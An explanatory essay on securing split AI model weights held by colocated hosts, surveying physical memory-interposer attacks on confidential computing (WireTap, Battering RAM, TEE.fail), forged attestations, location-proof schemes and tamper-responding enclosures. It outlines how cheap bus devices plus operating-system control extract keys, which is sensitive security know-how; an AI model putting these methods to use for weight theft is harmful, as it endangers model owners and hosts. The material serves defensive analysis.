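Someone with a key to the cage still needs equipment that can read a running server's memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, and describes building it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. In 2025 a Belgian and British team carried out a different attack with a circuit board that cost less than 50 euros. Both attacks defeated confidential computing, which is meant to protect data while a program is using it. But at least one of them also needed control of the server's operating system, which a colocation technician doesn't normally have.

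### Where the share has to be readable

Disk encryption does not protect data once a server has loaded it into memory. On an ordinary server, the data then travels unencrypted over the wires between the memory modules and the processor, and a technician with the right device on those wires could copy it.

Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because it lets a computer calculate with numbers that stay encrypted. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes at least a thousand times as much computation as secure multi-party computation (MPC), which is itself too slow for a frontier model.

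Confidential computing instead moves the decryption inside the processor chip. In AMD's version, described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares the physical one with others. The chip's memory controller uses this key to encrypt data written to memory and decrypt it when it is read back. The key never leaves the chip in readable form, so even an administrator with full control of the physical machine can't look it up.

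Full memory encryption defeats some simple thefts. In a cold-boot attack, for example, a thief cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the attacks that encryption stops, since the thief gets only scrambled data.

The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed report on the software it started. The signature traces back to a secret in the chip and to the manufacturer's certificates. A model's owner could refuse to send a share to any machine without a valid report. The report shows that the machine started the expected program on a genuine chip. It doesn't show whether the program has bugs or where the machine is.

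Asad and colleagues also list the threats AMD's design is meant to protect against: the software that runs the physical machine, cloud employees with administrator rights, other tenants, and technicians who handle machines that are switched off. But the design assumes that whoever houses a running machine won't attack its hardware. A cloud company usually both administers and houses its machines, so the design covers attacks by its administrators but relies on its building staff not to tamper with running hardware.

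Colocation splits these roles between the host and its landlord. Confidential computing therefore protects a share from the host's administrators but depends on the landlord's good behaviour.

### Why encrypted memory can leak

Intel (2022) explains that its memory encryption depends on the data's physical address, so the same value is encrypted differently at different addresses. But if a program writes the same value to the same physical address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, as long as the key hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

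Suppose one spot in memory always holds either "yes" or "no", which the chip encrypts as K7 and P2. An observer who learns that K7 means "yes" can read every later answer in that spot. AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit keys in later chips, but longer keys don't prevent this attack because the observer doesn't need the key.

The trick works only when the data has few enough possible values to list in a dictionary. The cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for two 64-bit shares. Two random shares together have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to list.

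Cryptographic keys are random too, but the researchers were able to extract them because a program may process a key a few bits at a time, and a 4-bit piece has only 16 possible values. With a split model, a thief is more likely to use this kind of leak to get the keys that protect a share on disk or on the network than to read the share directly.

Intel once sold personal-computer chips that avoided this problem by changing the encryption with every write. Sakurai (2026) says in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued them, partly for performance reasons. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer method let Intel increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. At 8 bytes per share, 512 megabytes holds about 67 million weights, fewer than even BERT-Base has.

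### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and the rest of the server.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University created WireTap, an attack that only observes memory traffic. It cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The attack targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects part of a program, on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers extracted the attestation signing key of a machine in "fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), which took 45 minutes according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

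Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that interferes with the memory instead of only observing it. The device behaves normally until someone switches it on, then redirects the processor's requests to other parts of the memory (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker can use this to corrupt protected data or replay old versions of it. The attack affects Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory.

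The delay matters because a device that misbehaves only later can pass the check AMD runs when the server starts. AMD added that check after an earlier attack. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes how one-time access to a memory module and about $10 of equipment were enough to break AMD's attestation. In its statement on Battering RAM, KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff as one way for an attacker to get access, and says the attack leaves no trace. That presumably means no trace on the machine itself, since the operator could still have a record of the technician's visit.

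TEE.fail, by the team behind WireTap, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Liu and colleagues ran their MPC speed tests on a Xeon Gold 5520+, a fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processor.

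On the Intel machine, the team extracted a key that let them sign false attestations for any computer. This broke the guarantees of SGX and of TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's newer chips can hide even the encrypted data from the software that runs the physical machine, but not from a device on the wires.

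The team doesn't report extracting AMD's own attestation key. Sakurai notes that Intel's technologies keep their attestation key in main memory, where physical attacks can expose it.

| Attack | Memory | Protection defeated | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Gained access to protected memory |
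| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation and signing keys |

TEE.fail also shows the risk of giving many machines the same secret. The blockchain network Secret, then worth about $57 million, gave every machine that validates transactions the same master key. The researchers attacked one machine and got the key to the whole network. A model split across hosts wouldn't fail this way, because one host's share reveals nothing about the weights.

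### Outside the warranty

The chip makers don't intend to stop these attacks on existing processors. Intel's October 2025 announcement kept the company's policy of treating them as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers the attacks out of scope. Intel also told the TEE.fail team that it can't change the memory encryption on current chips with a software update.

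Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that the manufacturers were right to exclude physical tampering from what they promise. That is fair as a description of the product, since neither company claimed its product could resist someone with a probe. But the exclusion means that chip makers don't promise a host in a colocation building any protection from people with keys to its cage.

AMD's startup check suggests that chipmakers can defend against more physical attacks. Stronger encryption could stop still more, but De Meulemeester and Wilke say that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it, so the owner of a split model probably shouldn't plan on a hardware fix soon.

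### A technician without a password

The TEE.fail device could monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, the separate paths between processor and memory, so the researchers also had to change the operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the attack as taking about three minutes, but that figure applies only if the attacker has already compromised the operating system's core.

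A malicious cloud company could meet both requirements, because it controls both the building and the software on its machines. In colocation, the operator's technician has physical access, but the host's administrators have the passwords. Battering RAM presumably needs some software control too, since a program on the machine has to use the redirected data.

| Server's protection | Technician with a listening device | Hacker who controls the operating system | Both together |
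|---|---|---|---|
| None | Can read data on the tapped channel | Can read the share | Can read the share |
| Memory encryption only | Sees scrambled data | Can read the share | Can read the share |
| Confidential computing | Sees scrambled data | Can't read the share, by design | Can extract keys, as TEE.fail showed |

This changes the earlier count of break-ins a thief needs. With an accomplice at an operator that has access to *r* hosts' ordinary servers, the thief must break into *t* + 1 − *r* more hosts. If every host uses confidential computing and the thief relies on an attack like TEE.fail, the thief must break into the software of *t* + 1 hosts, however many of them the operator houses. With *t* = 1 and all three hosts at one operator, the number of break-ins rises from zero to two.

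The calculation assumes that nobody has a better attack and that hosts keep technicians away from their software. If a host leaves an administrator logged in at the console or lets technicians use a management account, the technicians have both physical and software access.

Even on unencrypted servers, a device on one channel would capture only part of a share. A thief who needs two shares and taps one of 16 channels at each host could recover a weight only if the taps captured its number from both hosts. If the hosts arrange their memory independently, that would happen for only about 1 in 256 weights, compared with 1 in 16 for a thief who taps one channel of an ordinary server that holds the whole model. More devices would capture more, but they would also be easier to find.

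Fitting a device is easier to notice than using it. Technicians normally have to switch a server off to change its memory modules, so the host would see an outage. But a technician could fit the device during a genuine repair, so the host should perhaps have its own employee inspect the machine afterwards, before releasing the keys.

The TEE.fail team also used a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument that records electrical signals and would be harder to hide in a rack than Battering RAM's small board. Neither team tested whether a tenant using the server would have noticed the equipment.

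### Memory inside the chip package

Large AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs, which have their main memory in the same package as the processor. This memory has no removable module, so there is nowhere to insert the kind of interposer used in these attacks. De Meulemeester and Wilke consider such integrated memory one of two principled countermeasures, along with stronger encryption, though they note that it is inflexible and limits how much memory a machine can have.

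None of the three attacks read an accelerator's own memory. TEE.fail instead attacked Nvidia's attestation, using a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer to pass the check. The language-model interface it ran had none of the promised protection. A model's owner who relied on that check could have sent a share to an unprotected machine.

This result is serious, but it doesn't show that a technician could copy weights from a GPU in someone else's rack. Chuang and colleagues' 2026 poster reports no such theft, and Sakurai's September 2026 proposal covers only attacks on processors and their separate memory modules. These experiments therefore didn't test the obstacle posed by the accelerator's package.

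The host's choice of software affects how much this obstacle helps. The MPC programs that Liu and colleagues tested run on ordinary processors, so the shares sit in removable memory. World's iris-matching system runs on GPUs and should expose less, although the keys and the programs that load the data may still use removable memory.

### The dispute over Anthropic's weights

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them partly on servers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued there that this probably broke Anthropic's security policy. The policy promised strong protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams, and he thought that should include such teams at the three cloud companies.

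He argued that a team at a cloud company, with an executive's approval, could alter its access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to another of its servers. The team would then have nearly unlimited physical access and could extract the weights without much difficulty. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applies the same level of protection in its cloud environments as elsewhere. Another Anthropic employee said the policy didn't cover the attack Habryka described, because it excluded some insiders, who could include people at partner companies. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines without permission to use the weights would find it quite difficult to steal them, but said he wasn't confident.

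They also disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and thought Anthropic's reading could extend it to 2,000 or 3,000. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. In a shared building, though, a count of authorised people would miss any technician who has a key to the cage but no permission to see data.

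One commenter argued that physical access to a data hall doesn't give anyone access to customers' data in a competently run cloud. The commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System, which has "zero operator access", meaning that even Amazon's most privileged employees have no administrator route to customers' data. The commenter added that NCC Group, a security firm, had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Someone replied that a "mildly sophisticated" security team with unlimited access to a typical rack could still get model weights while the machines were using them.

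The experiments support part of that reply. The equipment is cheap, and Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists could assemble it. A cloud company's own team could probably get the software control that TEE.fail needs. But the researchers extracted small keys rather than terabytes of weights, and they didn't read an accelerator's memory. The reply is plausible for a typical AI rack, but nobody has publicly demonstrated it.

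None of the three attacks targeted Nitro, so they don't refute the defence of Amazon either. A system without administrator logins would make an attack like TEE.fail harder by blocking its software half. But removing logins doesn't stop a device from recording signals on a wire, and the commenter doesn't mention any test in which someone attached such a device. Nitro is therefore good evidence that Amazon can keep out a curious employee with a password, but much weaker evidence that it can keep out a team able to open the server.

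A colocation technician is in a worse position than the espionage team Habryka imagined, because the host controls where its software runs and the technician can't redirect a new copy of the model to another machine. But a hacker who had already broken into the host could bribe the technician to get the physical access that confidential computing was supposed to make useless.

### Proving where a server is

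Keeping the hosts in separate buildings doesn't protect against false attestations. A thief could extract a signing key from a server of their own and use it to pass off an unprotected computer as a trustworthy one. If the model's owner sent shares to any machine with a valid attestation report, one stolen key might be enough to obtain the shares meant for all three hosts, even if each host were in a different operator's building.

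One defence is to accept only particular chips in known locations. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are already introducing lists of accepted chips or other location checks.

*Proof of Cloud* ties the processor's report to a second report from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what software a machine has started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM as part of its own data center. The two reports share some measurements, and one contains a fingerprint of the key that signs the other. If an attacker combines reports from two different machines, the mismatch should reveal it.

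Rezabek and colleagues assume that the attacker can control all the software on the physical machine but cannot physically tamper with it. They treat the data center as a disinterested party that both sides can trust. This assumption relies on the data center's reputation, just as Liu and colleagues' argument relies on the reputation of cloud companies, and both arguments are equally weak when a technician takes a bribe.

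The design also fits clouds better than colocation. The certificate should come from someone who can vouch for the machine's physical security. In a colocation building, that would have to be the operator, even though the host owns the server.

*TEE Anchor* does something similar without a TPM. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the owner checks that the certified identifier matches the one in the processor's attestation. Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra checking time on Intel machines, while Rezabek and colleagues' method needs 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM report alone. The difference hardly matters for a host that checks only when a server starts.

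An organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker, which would help if a server went missing. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, such as a malicious technician in the building that houses them, and leaves the organisation responsible for keeping them out.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a signed statement of who owns an Intel machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of processors and their physical locations. According to Sakurai, adding a machine takes a majority vote, and the alliance's checks can include members witnessing the machine in person and radio tags that reveal tampering.

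| Scheme | Who vouches | What a certificate or entry would show for a colocated server |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Cloud* | The infrastructure provider | That the server is in the landlord's facility, if the landlord certifies it |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation | That the signer manages the server, whether the signer is the host or the landlord |
| Intel's ownership statement | The machine's owner | That the host owns the server, without naming the landlord |
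| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations | Where members verified the server to be |

All four can help keep a share off a thief's own machine, but the people at the approved site could still attack the machine there. The Alliance spreads the decision to approve a machine among several organisations, but its members don't watch the server every day afterwards. The other three rely on one organisation's assurance.

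The owner of a split model could also use location proofs to check whether two hosts use the same colocation operator, rather than relying only on the hosts' answers. If operators signed a certificate for every server in their buildings, the owner could see when the same operator had signed for both hosts. A register of locations would show when two hosts were at the same address. The owner would still have to match subsidiaries to their parent companies, and hosts might object to publishing where they keep their machines.

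### Cages that erase their contents

A tamper-responding enclosure is meant to protect a server from the people at its site. Liu and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a cage with sensors that would detect a break-in and signal the processor to clear its memory immediately. A simpler version would cut the power, and a more drastic one would physically damage the server.

Some hardware security modules, the small devices where banks and others keep important keys, erase the keys when someone opens the case. Such a module could guard a server's disk key until the server starts, but it couldn't protect a share afterwards, because the share has to be in the memory of the server that computes with it.

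An enclosure around a whole AI server would be much harder to build. The server needs power, network cables and a lot of cooling, and a probe could enter through any of the openings these require. A sensitive alarm could shut down the model whenever someone bumped the rack, while a less sensitive one might miss a careful intruder. A useful test would have to measure both kinds of error on a running server while people who know the design try to get in.

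An enclosure that worked would reduce the owner's need to trust the operator more than any location proof would, because a technician couldn't read a share simply by deciding to break the rules. The owner would have to trust the manufacturer and whoever installs the enclosure, since it wouldn't help if an attacker's device were already inside the server. The operator could still take the model offline by setting off the alarm. With three hosts in one building, a fault or an angry employee could erase all three shares from memory at once, so each host would need an encrypted copy of its share stored elsewhere.

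Repairs would also become harder. A technician who opened the enclosure to replace a memory module would trigger the erasure unless the host had already shut the server down. Somebody would then have to inspect the machine, close the enclosure and switch the alarm back on. The host could not leave this to the operator's technician without trusting the person the enclosure was meant to keep out, so it would have to send one of its own employees for a repair it now gives to remote hands.
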